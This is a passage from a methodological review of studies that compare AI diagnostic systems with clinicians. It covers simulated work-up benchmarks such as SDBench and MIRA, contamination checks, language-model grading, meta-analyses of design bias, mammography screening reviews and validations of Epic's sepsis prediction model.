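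The remaining experiment used 143 clinicopathological conferences from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. In these teaching cases, an expert reasons towards a diagnosis that the journal then reveals. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 78.3% of cases, and its first suggestion was correct in 52%. On 101 of the cases, it also outperformed physicians whom another team had tested earlier.

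The journal version is more cautious than the preprint. It drops "superhuman" from the title and no longer states that the researchers found consistent superhuman performance in every experiment. Brodeur and colleagues added that tidy, curated cases may overstate how well models would do with messy records, and that o1 did not always clearly improve on earlier models. The emergency results changed little from the preprint, where the triage figures for 79 cases were 65.8%, 54.4% and 48.1%.

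### A simulated work-up

Nori and colleagues objected that most evaluations give the model a complete summary, although in practice a doctor has to find out what matters. Their Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, or SDBench, turns 304 of the same journal's teaching cases, published between 2017 and 2025, into interactive cases. Each starts with a summary of two or three sentences. The model or physician then asks questions, orders tests, and eventually commits to a single diagnosis.

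A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. It doesn't interpret results. A third language model, the judge, compares the final diagnosis with the one in the journal. MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, another chooses tests, and the others challenge the leading diagnosis, object to wasteful spending and check for errors.

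The gatekeeper also invents findings. Published cases omit most of the tests that someone might reasonably order, and in pilot runs Nori and colleagues answered requests for missing tests with "Not Available". From this, participants could tell which lines of inquiry the original doctors had not followed. The researchers therefore had the gatekeeper invent a realistic result that fitted the rest of the case, with no sign that it was invented. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses, including both real and invented findings. They flagged eight as possible problems but decided after discussion that none had given away the diagnosis.

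That review looked for leaks, but invented findings could also distort the test by making simulated patients more typical than real ones. If a disease raises a certain enzyme in 60% of patients and the published case doesn't mention the enzyme, a gatekeeper given the diagnosis may return a raised value almost every time. Typical patients are easier to diagnose for anyone familiar with the textbook picture, which language models have learned very well. Nobody has measured whether this happens or how much it matters.

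Nori and colleagues compared the models with 21 physicians in the United States and Britain, who had a median of 12 years of experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They used the same interface as the models and could take as long as they liked, but they could not use search engines, language models or other online sources, because the answers are online. The physicians attempted only the 56 newest cases and gave 764 diagnoses, spending an average of 11.8 minutes on each.

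| | Correct | Estimated cost of tests and visits per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3, an OpenAI model, with a simple prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, cheaper setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The amount of testing works rather like a threshold, since participants who order more tests usually solve more cases. The most useful comparison with the physicians is therefore the cheaper setting, which cost less than they did and was still right four times as often. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) claims a rate more than four times the physicians', but this is based on the 85.5% result, which took more than twice the physicians' spending. The models' percentages cover all 304 cases and the physicians' only 56, but this does not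 inflate the gap, because the models tended to do slightly better on those 56.

Most of the lead over physicians comes from o3 itself. With no budget limit, MAI-DxO raised o3's accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, though it cut the cost of testing considerably. MAI-DxO's orchestration helped weaker models more, and raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across models.

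The main reason for caution is the selection of cases. Every patient in SDBench has a disease that the journal thought worth teaching, and none is healthy or has a passing complaint. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives. A system that suggests rare diseases too readily would not score worse on these cases, but in an ordinary clinic it would send many healthy people for scans. They also concede that generalists would normally refer such patients to specialists. Even the best of the 21 physicians solved only 41% of the cases.

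### What changed in the *Science* version

In the 2026 study, a group of physicians could use textbooks and the internet, which narrowed the 61-point gap between doctors and MAI-DxO on the published puzzles by only about 14 points. The study also included real emergency patients, and the gap was smaller for them.

Nori, Daswani and colleagues report on the benchmark's website, *SDBench*, that these patients came from MIMIC, a database of de-identified hospital records. The records resemble discharge summaries, so they are tidier than the notes in the o1 study because a doctor who already knew the outcome decided what to include.

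Сизов (2026) also reports, in the Ukrainian news article *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, that the best results came with OpenAI's newer models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and that much of the improvement came from stronger base models.

Microsoft has released the code, so other teams can check its claims and run any model through the same exchange, although they need a licence for the journal's cases and approved access to the hospital records. The exchange is still a simulation, and a real patient might forget an important detail. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, told Reuters that "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary", yet each case opens with a short summary, and in the 2025 version the gatekeeper answered in clinical language.

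### MIRA and the recorded diagnosis

A retrospective study of MIRA also simulated the work-up, but it used real emergency records to recreate more than 500 patients in a simulated emergency department (TU Dresden, 2026). MIRA could take a history, order tests and imaging, prescribe drugs, plan surgery and admit the patient, choosing from more than 85,000 options. It reached the right diagnosis in 88.9% of cases across eight disease categories, according to The Decoder.

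The label was the diagnosis documented in the dataset, MIMIC-IV, whose records come from Beth Israel Deaconess. The doctors who treated these patients would score 100% by definition, so the study cannot compare MIRA with them. The cases were also limited to eight categories, which makes the task narrower than diagnosis in a real emergency department, where a patient could have almost anything.

A second language model played the patient. Its answers matched the histories in the clinical notes, according to Nature Asia, and The Decoder reports that it disclosed only information from the actual record. This avoids the invented findings of SDBench but brings back the problem that Microsoft's pilot runs exposed, because the notes record what the original doctor thought worth asking about. An answer about recent travel suggests that travel mattered, and the lack of an answer shows that the doctor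 did not pursue the topic. Neither method is clearly better, and a team could run the same cases both ways to see whether the ranking changes.

Topol's *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine* lists a comparison group of four board-certified physicians and a mixed group of two board-certified physicians and two residents. The mixed group did worse than the first group on every task. With so few people, the result depends heavily on who they were, as it did with the radiologist panels. The Next Web reports that the system matched doctors and in places beat them, but also that the patients were simulated and text-only and that the experts behind the system say it is not ready for real medicine.

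All three teams took their real emergency patients from one Boston hospital, so its notes, referral patterns and patients' illnesses shaped all of these results. Success in the three studies is therefore weaker evidence about other hospitals than success at three separate hospitals would be.

### Cases the model may have seen before

A language model's training text may include the cases that researchers later use to test it. The journal's conferences are behind a paywall, but other websites discuss them, so a model could have learned which rare disease caused an unusual combination of symptoms. This is called training-data contamination, and it would raise the model's score on published cases without helping it with new patients.

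Researchers usually check whether a model saw the cases in training by comparing its accuracy on cases published before and after its training cutoff. The o1-preview model's main training data ended in October 2023. Brodeur and colleagues found that its list included the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the conferences published before then and 73.5% of those published after (*p* = 0.59), and concluded that there was no evidence of a significant difference. But judging from the percentages, only about 34 cases came after the cutoff, compared with 109 before it. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about −10 to 23 percentage points, so this check could not have ruled out a large effect.

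A larger check for memorisation would take years. Suppose a model can solve 60% of new cases and has memorised the answers to 30% of the old ones. It will score 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 72% on the old cases, 12 points above its true ability. Detecting that drop with 80% power takes about 240 cases on each side of the training cutoff. The journal published 143 suitable conferences in less than four years, so at that rate 240 new ones would take more than six years, and the model would probably be out of use by then.

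Nori and colleagues kept their 56 newest cases hidden from the development team until they had settled their methods, partly to test for memorisation. The system did about as well on these as on the other 248. In a caption in their preprint, they describe cases published after the cutoff as "provably outside the training corpora", but in the text they say only that most of the 56 were published after the cutoffs of the models tested. GPT-5.5 is newer than o3 and was probably trained on later text, so its training data may include cases from early 2025 that o3 could not have seen. If the 2026 study used the same 304 cases, their publication dates are weaker evidence against memorisation there than in the preprint.

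Unpublished cases are a better safeguard against memorisation. The six diagnostic vignettes in the o1 study come from research in the 1990s, and their owners have kept them unpublished to prevent memorisation. Hospital records offer similar protection, but MIMIC is open to any researcher who completes the training and signs an agreement, so it is less secure than records that never leave the hospital. The drawback is that outsiders can't examine the data. Brodeur and colleagues, for example, cannot share their emergency records because of patient privacy.

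The models' leads were smaller on the less exposed cases. MAI-DxO led physicians with references by 47 points on the published puzzles and by 34 on the hospital records. The difference could arise because MAI-DxO had memorised some of the puzzles, or because the physicians found the hospital cases easier, as their scores suggest. Memorisation is unlikely to account for the whole lead on the puzzles, since MAI-DxO did as well on the newest cases in 2025, but the possibility makes the exact size of the lead uncertain.

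### When a language model can do the grading

Researchers can score yes-or-no answers by counting, but free-text diagnoses need a judge to decide whether they are correct. Using physicians to judge SDBench's thousands of answers from many models would have been slow and expensive, so Nori and colleagues used o3, with a five-point scale that physicians had written. A 5 means the answer is clinically identical to the label or more specific, and a 4 means the core disease is right and treatment would stay largely the same. A score of 4 or more counted as correct.

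To check the judge, physicians at Microsoft independently graded 56 of MAI-DxO's diagnoses and 56 of the human participants'. When each grade was reduced to right or wrong, kappa between the judge and the physicians was 0.70 for MAI-DxO's answers and 0.87 for the humans'. They disagreed on five of the 112 answers, and in four of those the physicians thought the judge had been too strict. The 0.70 understates the agreement, because most of MAI-DxO's answers were correct. Such an imbalance lowers kappa, just as a rare disease does.

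Microsoft's judge was o3, which also powered the best version of MAI-DxO. This judge is much safer than the language models that wrote labels for MedCalc-Bench, because it is given the true diagnosis and only has to decide whether two descriptions match. It could still be lenient towards answers phrased the way it would phrase them. The check therefore has to cover the doctors' answers and MAI-DxO's separately, because a judge that is too strict only with doctors distorts the comparison more than one that is too strict with everyone.

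Whether its errors matter depends on the size of the gap in accuracy. Even if all five disagreements had fallen in one set of 56, the observed error rate there would have been 9%, and the true rate plausibly as high as 20%. An error rate that high could not erase a 60-point lead over physicians, but it is far larger than the 3.3 points that separated MAI-DxO from o3 alone. To claim a lead of a few points, a team would need physicians to regrade several hundred answers from each side without knowing which side had written them.

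## Surveys of accuracy studies

Researchers can rarely tell from a single study how much its design affected the result. If they group many studies by design, they can estimate how much a flaw such as recruiting healthy volunteers usually raises measured accuracy, and check whether models still outperform clinicians in the better-designed studies.

### How much a flawed design adds

A meta-analysis combines many studies of the same test. Some will have recruited patients well and others badly, so comparing the results of the two groups gives an estimate of how bad recruitment affects measured accuracy. *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) made such comparisons across 184 studies. It measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in diseased patients divided by the odds in disease-free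 patients. For a test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, those odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 4, so the ratio is 16.

Researchers repeated the analysis in 2006 on 487 studies from 31 other meta-analyses, this time adjusting for several design features at once. The table shows how much each feature multiplied the diagnostic odds ratio. The last column applies the multiplier to a test whose true sensitivity and specificity are both 80%.

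| Design feature | Year of analysis | Multiplier (95% confidence interval) | The 80% test would seem to have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients and a separate control group | 1999 | 3.0 (2.0–4.5) | 87% |
| Severe cases and healthy controls | 2006 | 4.9 (0.6–37.3) | 90% |
| Different reference tests for positive and negative results | 1999 | 2.2 (1.5–3.3) | 86% |
| Two or more reference standards | 2006 | 1.6 (not significant) | 83% |
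| Patients not enrolled consecutively | 2006 | 1.5 (1.0–2.1) | 83% |
| Data collected retrospectively | 2006 | 1.6 (1.1–2.2) | 83% |

The figure of 4.9 comes from only five studies of two tests. The inflation was severe for a blood test for bacterial infection and much smaller for an alcohol questionnaire, so no single correction factor would suit every test. Retrospective collection probably inflates accuracy because, once testing is over, researchers struggle to apply clear entry criteria or to trace patients whose results nobody verified.

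Studies that enrolled people because a doctor had referred them for the test found lower accuracy than studies that enrolled people because of their symptoms, and the odds ratio was half as large. Doctors may treat the most obvious cases without the test and never order it for people who seem well, which would leave the doubtful cases in these studies.

Only 15 of the 218 test evaluations in the 1999 analysis met all eight of its quality criteria, and only one of the 487 studies in the 2006 analysis had no design faults. Studies with a particular flaw may also differ from the rest in other ways, so the multipliers are rough estimates.

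The two analyses also describe one test at a time. In the 400-record example, the diagnostic odds ratio is 108 for the model and 53 for the clinicians. If a flaw tripled both, the model's ratio would still be about twice the clinicians'. A flaw distorts the comparison only if it changes one ratio by a larger factor than the other, and neither analysis examined whether this happens.

### Rules and imaging models against clinicians

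A 2015 review by Sanders and colleagues found that simple prediction rules rarely beat clinical judgement. It included only rules that researchers had tested on new patients. The reviewers judged 27 of the 31 studies to be at high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. Researchers had often worked out the rule's result afterwards from the records, and the reviewers usually could not tell whether they knew the diagnosis when they did so. Knowing it would bias the comparison in the rule's favour. Even so, the rules missed a larger share of diagnoses than the clinicians in eight of the 46 comparisons. Because the likely bias favoured the rules, the finding that they rarely beat clinical judgement is fairly robust.

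Reviews of image-reading models from around 2020 are now mostly of historical interest, but they show how little evidence there was when the first claims of superiority appeared. *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases* (2019) covers 82 studies, of which 25 tested a model on outside data and only 14 also compared it with professionals on the same sample. In those 14, the models had a pooled sensitivity of 87.0% and specificity of 92.5%, compared with 86.4% and 90.5% for the professionals. The review used the most accurate result from each study, which favors whichever side had more attempts.

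*Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 81 non-randomised studies that compared an imaging model with at least one expert. The median number of experts was four, fewer than the five readers in the earlier example, whose results could not support a general claim. Only nine studies were prospective, and six tested the model in a working clinic. In 61 of the 81 studies, the abstract described the model as at least comparable to clinicians. None of the 23 abstracts that called the model superior mentioned the need for further prospective trials.

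Later surveys found much the same designs. *Unassisted Clinicians Versus Deep Learning–Assisted Clinicians in Image-Based Cancer Diagnostics* (Xue, Si and colleagues, 2023) collected 48 studies of whether a model helps clinicians, 47 of them retrospective. Only four had calculated the required number of cases in advance, and 16 had excluded poor-quality images, which a clinic cannot do. With a model's help, clinicians' pooled sensitivity rose from 83% to 88% and their specificity from 86% to 88%. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making* (Santos and Amorim-Lopes, 2025) included only cancer models that had undergone both external validation and some assessment of clinical usefulness. Most of the 56 qualifying studies were still retrospective.

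### Breast screening in the laboratory and the clinic

*Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes* (Freeman, Geppert and colleagues, BMJ, 2021), a review of mammography models, gives the clearest contrast between study designs.

| | Radiologists reading in a laboratory | Radiologists' original decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 5 | 3 |
| Women | 1,086 | 79,910 |
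| Women with cancer | 520 (48%) | 1,878 (2.4%) |
| Systems more accurate than a single radiologist | 5 of 5 | 2 of 36 |

None of the 36 systems was more accurate than a consensus of two or more radiologists, although only two of the three large studies had recorded a consensus decision.

Thirty-one of the 36 systems were entries in a single competition, so the count of 34 out of 36 partly reflects that competition's weaker entries. But the best entry also did badly. With its threshold set to match the first radiologist's sensitivity in 68,008 Swedish women, its specificity was 88%, against 96.7% for the radiologist, or about 5,900 more false alarms. Some of these women may have had cancers that nobody diagnosed within the 12 months of follow-up. However, the study recorded only about 750 cancers in all, so even another 750 undiagnosed cancers would explain only a small part of the gap.

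The two systems that beat a single radiologist were Google's, on the American mammograms described earlier, and one of three anonymous commercial products. At the first reader's specificity, the commercial product found 81.9% of cancers and the reader found 77.4%. The radiologists' consensus decision found 85.0%, with fewer false alarms.

Only two of the five studies in the laboratory column tested a model by itself, and the other three tested radiologists with a model's help. Some of the case sets were also very unlike the cases a clinic sees. One set contained 122 women, about three-quarters of whom had a cancer that radiologists had originally missed. Seven radiologists who reread those images without help found 51% of the cancers on average. In another set, five radiologists falsely flagged a third of the healthy women, several times the rate in ordinary screening.

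Two of the three large studies were also enriched with extra cancers, so enrichment alone cannot explain why the results differ. The clearer difference is that the radiologists in the large studies had been making real decisions about patients.

All these systems are now old. Freeman and colleagues last searched for studies in May 2021 and warned that such systems can be out of date by the time a study appears. In the 2026 NHS study, a newer version of Google's model found more cancers than the first reader, with slightly more false alarms. The review therefore gives little evidence about which current model would beat a radiologist, but its warning about laboratory comparisons still applies.

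### Fourteen studies and no effect of enrichment

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, September 2026) seems to contradict the warning. The review pooled 14 studies of models working alone, with 1,214,885 examinations and 9,392 cancers, and found an AUC of 0.890. The average AUC was 0.891 in the five studies with enriched samples and 0.889 in the nine with consecutive samples (*p* = 0.94).

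The AUCs of the individual studies ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. The review therefore also gives a 95% prediction interval of 0.731 to 0.960, the range in which the AUC of a new study would probably fall. A hospital could buy a model with a pooled AUC of 0.89 and find that it does worse than an average radiologist, whose AUC was 0.814 in one large reader study. The average AUC was 0.928 in the four European studies and 0.840 in the six from outside Europe and North America. Ciurescu and colleagues caution against attributing this difference to geography, because the regions also differed in products, software versions and study designs.

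The absence of an enrichment effect is partly expected in theory. AUC compares diseased cases with disease-free ones, so it does not depend on how many there are of each. Including every cancer and a random sample of the healthy women changes the prevalence but not the makeup of either group, so the AUC should stay the same. Choosing cases for their difficulty or appearance does change the makeup of the groups, and Freeman and colleagues expected this kind of selection to distort results more. An analysis that labels both kinds of selection "enriched" can easily find no effect.

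The review also had little statistical power. Accuracy varied so much between studies that, if the true AUC in consecutive samples is 0.889, the AUC in enriched samples could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.83 to 0.93. In the 1999 analysis, separate control groups tripled the diagnostic odds ratio. If the ROC curve is symmetrical, that would raise an AUC of 0.89 to about 0.95, which the review would probably have detected. The multiplier of 1.5 for non-consecutive patients would raise it only to about 0.915, which the review would usually miss.

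The same caution applies to its finding that accuracy did not improve with publication year (*p* = 0.79), because the confidence interval is wide enough to include a rise from 0.84 in 2019 to 0.94 in 2025.

The two reviews also differ in that Freeman and colleagues compared models with radiologists, whereas the pooled AUC describes the models alone. Only three of the 14 studies reported an AUC for radiologists on the same cases.

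| Radiologists in the comparison | Model's AUC | Radiologists' AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 101 radiologists, enriched set | 0.840 | 0.814 |
| Radiologists' assessments, Korean screening | 0.800 | 0.740 |
| Radiologists who interpreted the same screens, population cohort | 0.830 | 0.930 |

More than a million examinations provide only three direct comparisons on this measure, and the radiologists did much better in one of them.

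A model can also have a high AUC and still compare poorly with clinicians. Both reviews draw on the Swedish competition data, where the AUC was 0.903 but the best entrant raised thousands more false alarms than the radiologist. Ciurescu and colleagues advise readers to give more weight to sensitivity and specificity, because AUC also reflects thresholds that no screening programme would use. In the nine studies that reported them, pooled sensitivity was 73.3% and pooled specificity was 92.4%. Two of the nine chose the threshold on the test data, which inflates both figures.

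Thresholds also transfer poorly to new settings. Ciurescu and colleagues cite a British screening programme where the vendor's recommended threshold would have recalled 48.3% of women. Local adjustment reduced the recall rate to 13.0%, but a software upgrade on the mammography machines then roughly tripled it.

### Language models and authorised devices

Takita, Kabata and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison*, pooled 83 studies of generative models, most of them language models. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* reports that the models' average diagnostic accuracy was 52.1%, which did not differ significantly from that of non-expert physicians (a gap of 0.6 points, *p* = 0.93) but was 15.8 points lower than that of experts (*p* = 0.007). Most of the studies did not report their prompts in a standard way,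 so nobody can tell how much accuracy would have improved with better prompts.

*Evaluating Generative AI in Medical Diagnosis* reports that restricting the analysis to studies at low risk of bias left the results largely unchanged. The models included GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, which are several generations behind current ones, so the 52.1% accuracy is a poor guide to what a language model can do now. It also does not contradict the Boston emergency experiment, in which a newer model was more accurate than two internists at triage. The choice of comparator still matters, because the same models looked equal to doctors or clearly worse depending on the doctors' expertise.

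There is less evidence on doctors who use language models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, call it preliminary and highly uncertain. In studies that also tested the model alone, doctors using the model did not always outperform it.

Regulators have also relied mainly on past cases. Ciurescu and colleagues cite a recent review of FDA-cleared mammography devices, which found that clearance rests predominantly on retrospective reader studies rather than prospective clinical outcomes. Clearance therefore usually reflects results on a fixed set of old mammograms, read in the laboratory conditions that Freeman and colleagues thought least like a clinic.

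### Tools for judging a study

Reviewers rate studies with standard tools, and authors follow standard checklists when they write them up. The two are easy to confuse.

| Tool | Purpose | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| QUADAS-2 | Rates the risk of bias in a study of diagnostic accuracy | Selection of patients, conduct of the test, the reference standard, and whether all patients received it and stayed in the analysis; also how well the study fits the reviewer's question |
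| QUADAS-C | Rates the risk of bias in a comparison of two tests | Whether the comparison was fair, for example whether both tests were used on the same patients |
| PROBAST+AI | Rates studies that build or test a prediction model | Participants, predictors, outcomes and statistical analysis |
| STARD-AI | Lists what authors should report | Studies of the diagnostic accuracy of AI |
| TRIPOD+AI | Lists what authors should report | Studies that build or test a prediction model |

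QUADAS-C has the most relevant questions for assessing a claim that a model is more accurate than clinicians. A study can measure the model's accuracy well and still compare it unfairly with clinicians, for instance by withholding the earlier images they normally use.

Reporting checklists assess whether a paper describes its methods, not whether those methods are biased. A paper could satisfy every relevant item in TRIPOD+AI and still greatly overstate a model's accuracy if, for example, it openly reported comparing cancer patients with healthy volunteers and picking the threshold that scored best on the test set. Ciurescu and colleagues acknowledge that they wrongly described TRIPOD+AI as a risk-of-bias tool when they first submitted their review. Citing a checklist is even weaker evidence of sound methods than satisfying it. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier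 Language Models* (2026), several of whose authors work for the AI company Doctorina, cites STARD-AI and TRIPOD-LLM, a version of TRIPOD for language models, but this alone cannot show that its comparison is fair.

Good reporting matters mainly because reviewers cannot rate what authors leave out. Nagendran and colleagues checked 81 studies against 29 items from an earlier version of TRIPOD. For 12 of the items, fewer than half of the studies complied. They also assessed the studies with PROBAST, the predecessor of PROBAST+AI, and judged 58 of the 81 to be at high risk of bias.

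Ratings also depend on who applies the tool. Both mammography reviews used QUADAS-2, and some of the same studies appear in both. Freeman and colleagues judged the reference standard to be at high or unclear risk of bias in 11 of 12 studies, whereas Ciurescu and colleagues found it the strongest area, with 81% of studies at low risk. Much of the difference is probably due to the teams' different criteria. Freeman and colleagues objected to follow-up of less than two years and to designs in which the original radiologist's decision determined who had a biopsy. Ciurescu and colleagues accepted 12 cancer-free months and were generally satisfied if a study traced later cancers through a registry. A "low risk" rating is therefore hard to interpret without the reviewers' reasons, which Ciurescu and colleagues published for every study.

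## What happened when models were followed into practice

A model's result on past records is useful mainly for predicting how it will do with later patients, whose doctors can see its output and act on it. Researchers have checked such predictions for a few models, including a sepsis alert used across the United States. The most complete evidence comes from mammography.

### A sepsis alert at a new hospital

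Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and prompt treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to more than half of US hospitals, offers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The company reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63.

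Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). At a threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, and only 843 of those patients had sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 septic patients (67%). Doctors had not given antibiotics in time to 183 of the 843, so staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts for each patient treated late.

The study mainly tested whether the model stayed accurate on the patients it was meant for, and any claim that it is more accurate than clinicians on those patients depends on that. The antibiotics analysis also compared the model with doctors' usual practice, and suggests that the model would have added little.

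In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Under that definition, a case that no clinician recognised would usually not count as sepsis, so missing it would not lower the model's measured accuracy. The Michigan team counted a stay as septic if it met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if it had a relevant diagnosis code plus two signs of inflammation and one failing organ within six hours. Singh thought Epic's definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful, but he did not call its analysis wrong.

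### When an alert comes too late to count

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) showed in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* how much the timing matters. Using 77,582 stays at the same hospital, they kept the model and the labels fixed and changed only the latest time at which a score could count.

| Scores counted until | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
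|---|---|---|---|
| The patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| The patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Doctors first acted as if they suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the septic stays, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already recognised the illness. A retrospective test that counts those scores credits the model with the doctor's diagnosis.

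Moving the cut-off from discharge to the onset of sepsis lowered the AUC by 0.25, more than the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. Timing could therefore explain the whole gap, but outsiders cannot tell how much it does explain without Epic's data.

The 0.47 probably understates the model's performance. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score. For a septic patient, that came from the few hours before treatment, whereas many patients without sepsis had days in which to reach a high score. The patients' records also contained less information at that early stage. Even so, there was little evidence that the model warned doctors about anything they had not noticed.

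### Version 2 and three definitions of sepsis

Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different type of algorithm that hospitals can retrain on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it in 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had just switched to it. Version 1 ran silently and had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84.

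| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of version 2 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that finds 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Septic patients left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Version 2 was better at every site. It also kept most of its accuracy, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors first showed signs of suspicion. But a threshold that suits one hospital would be badly wrong at another. At Michigan, Emory's threshold of 37 would find far fewer than 60% of the cases.

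The last row of the table covers patients who met the criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. Epic advises against using the score that early. Counting these patients as missed lowers the model's sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to about 42%, though no model could have flagged them much before they met the criteria.

Doctors at all four systems saw the alerts, and this could have distorted the labels. A patient counted as septic only if a doctor had ordered a culture and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt these orders. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the switch, so any distortion was probably small. They did not test whether patients did better.

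Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026) avoided that problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. They ran a locally trained version 2 on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham hospitals and evaluated it against three standard definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Septic encounters | AUC, all patients | AUC, patients admitted through the emergency department |
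|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1, used for US hospital quality reports | 2,366 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Sepsis-3, used in most research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Adult Sepsis Event, used for CDC surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 0.69 |

The model's AUC therefore ranges from 0.69 to 0.94, depending on the definition and the group of patients. The figures for all patients are higher because 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Hardly any of those patients had sepsis, and most were easy to tell apart from patients who did. This is the spectrum effect again, in a consecutive sample. The AUC for all patients is correct for a hospital that runs the model on everyone who arrives, but it is a poor guide to how well the model picks out septic patients on a ward.

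Measured accuracy also depends on how researchers count the scores. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 without local retraining on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. With one score per patient, the AUC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for each true one. When they checked every hour whether the latest scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, as many hospitals do, lowered the AUC to 0.53.

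Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual method of one score per patient overstates the model's accuracy, partly because it ignores false alerts that septic patients set off long before they develop sepsis. Their hourly method is a harsh test because half of the patients without sepsis left within five hours, so the later hours compare inpatients who resemble one another. But those are the patients a ward nurse has to judge when an alert appears. In the Mass General Brigham study, locally trained scores still had an AUC of 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours, so retraining may recover much of the lost accuracy.

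These studies show that version 2 predicts better than version 1, but not that it is more accurate than clinicians, because none of them scored doctors' predictions on the same patients.

### Why one validation is not enough

The Epic results fit Van Calster and colleagues' 2023 argument that nobody can validate a prediction model once and for all, because patients differ between places, measurement methods vary, and both change over time.

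Hospitals that use the same entry criteria can still have very different patients. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere, and every model discriminated better at the cancer centres. The first Epic model, by contrast, did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to Malcom in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

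A model's predictions can depend more on how patients are measured than on their bodies. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures on radiographs with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, weight and symptoms, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the imaging order, it fell to 0.52, close to chance. The model had apparently learned how the hospital handled patients whom doctors already suspected of having a fracture, so its AUC at another hospital would depend on whether staff there used their scanners in the same way.

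EuroSCORE, the heart-surgery model, ranked patients about equally well over time but increasingly overestimated their risk of death. Its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 across 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the start it predicted a death rate of 5.6%, and the actual rate was 4.1%. By the end it predicted 7.6%, nearly three times the actual rate of 2.8%. A comparison with clinicians that depends on a fixed threshold can therefore stop being valid while one based on ranking still holds.

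Van Calster and colleagues recommend testing a model locally before use, then monitoring and updating it. They also question some journals' requirement that each new model come with one external validation, since developers may report whichever site gave a good result. They accept that consistent validation results from dozens of recent settings would be reassuring, though no guarantee for a new one.

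### Mammography in live screening

In a prospective study of a mammography model, the clinic can call back women whom only the model flagged and find out whether they have cancer. Researchers cannot do this when they test the model on old scans.

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, followed a commercial model into practice. Two radiologists and the model read each mammogram independently, and the radiologists could not see the model's result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that a mammogram that passed the model's threshold went to the radiologists' consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected it. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) gives the results for several ways of combining the radiologists' and the model's readings.

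| Who read the mammogram | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4.50 | 2.93% |
| The model alone | 4.43 | 1.55% |
| One radiologist and the model | 4.70 | 2.80% |
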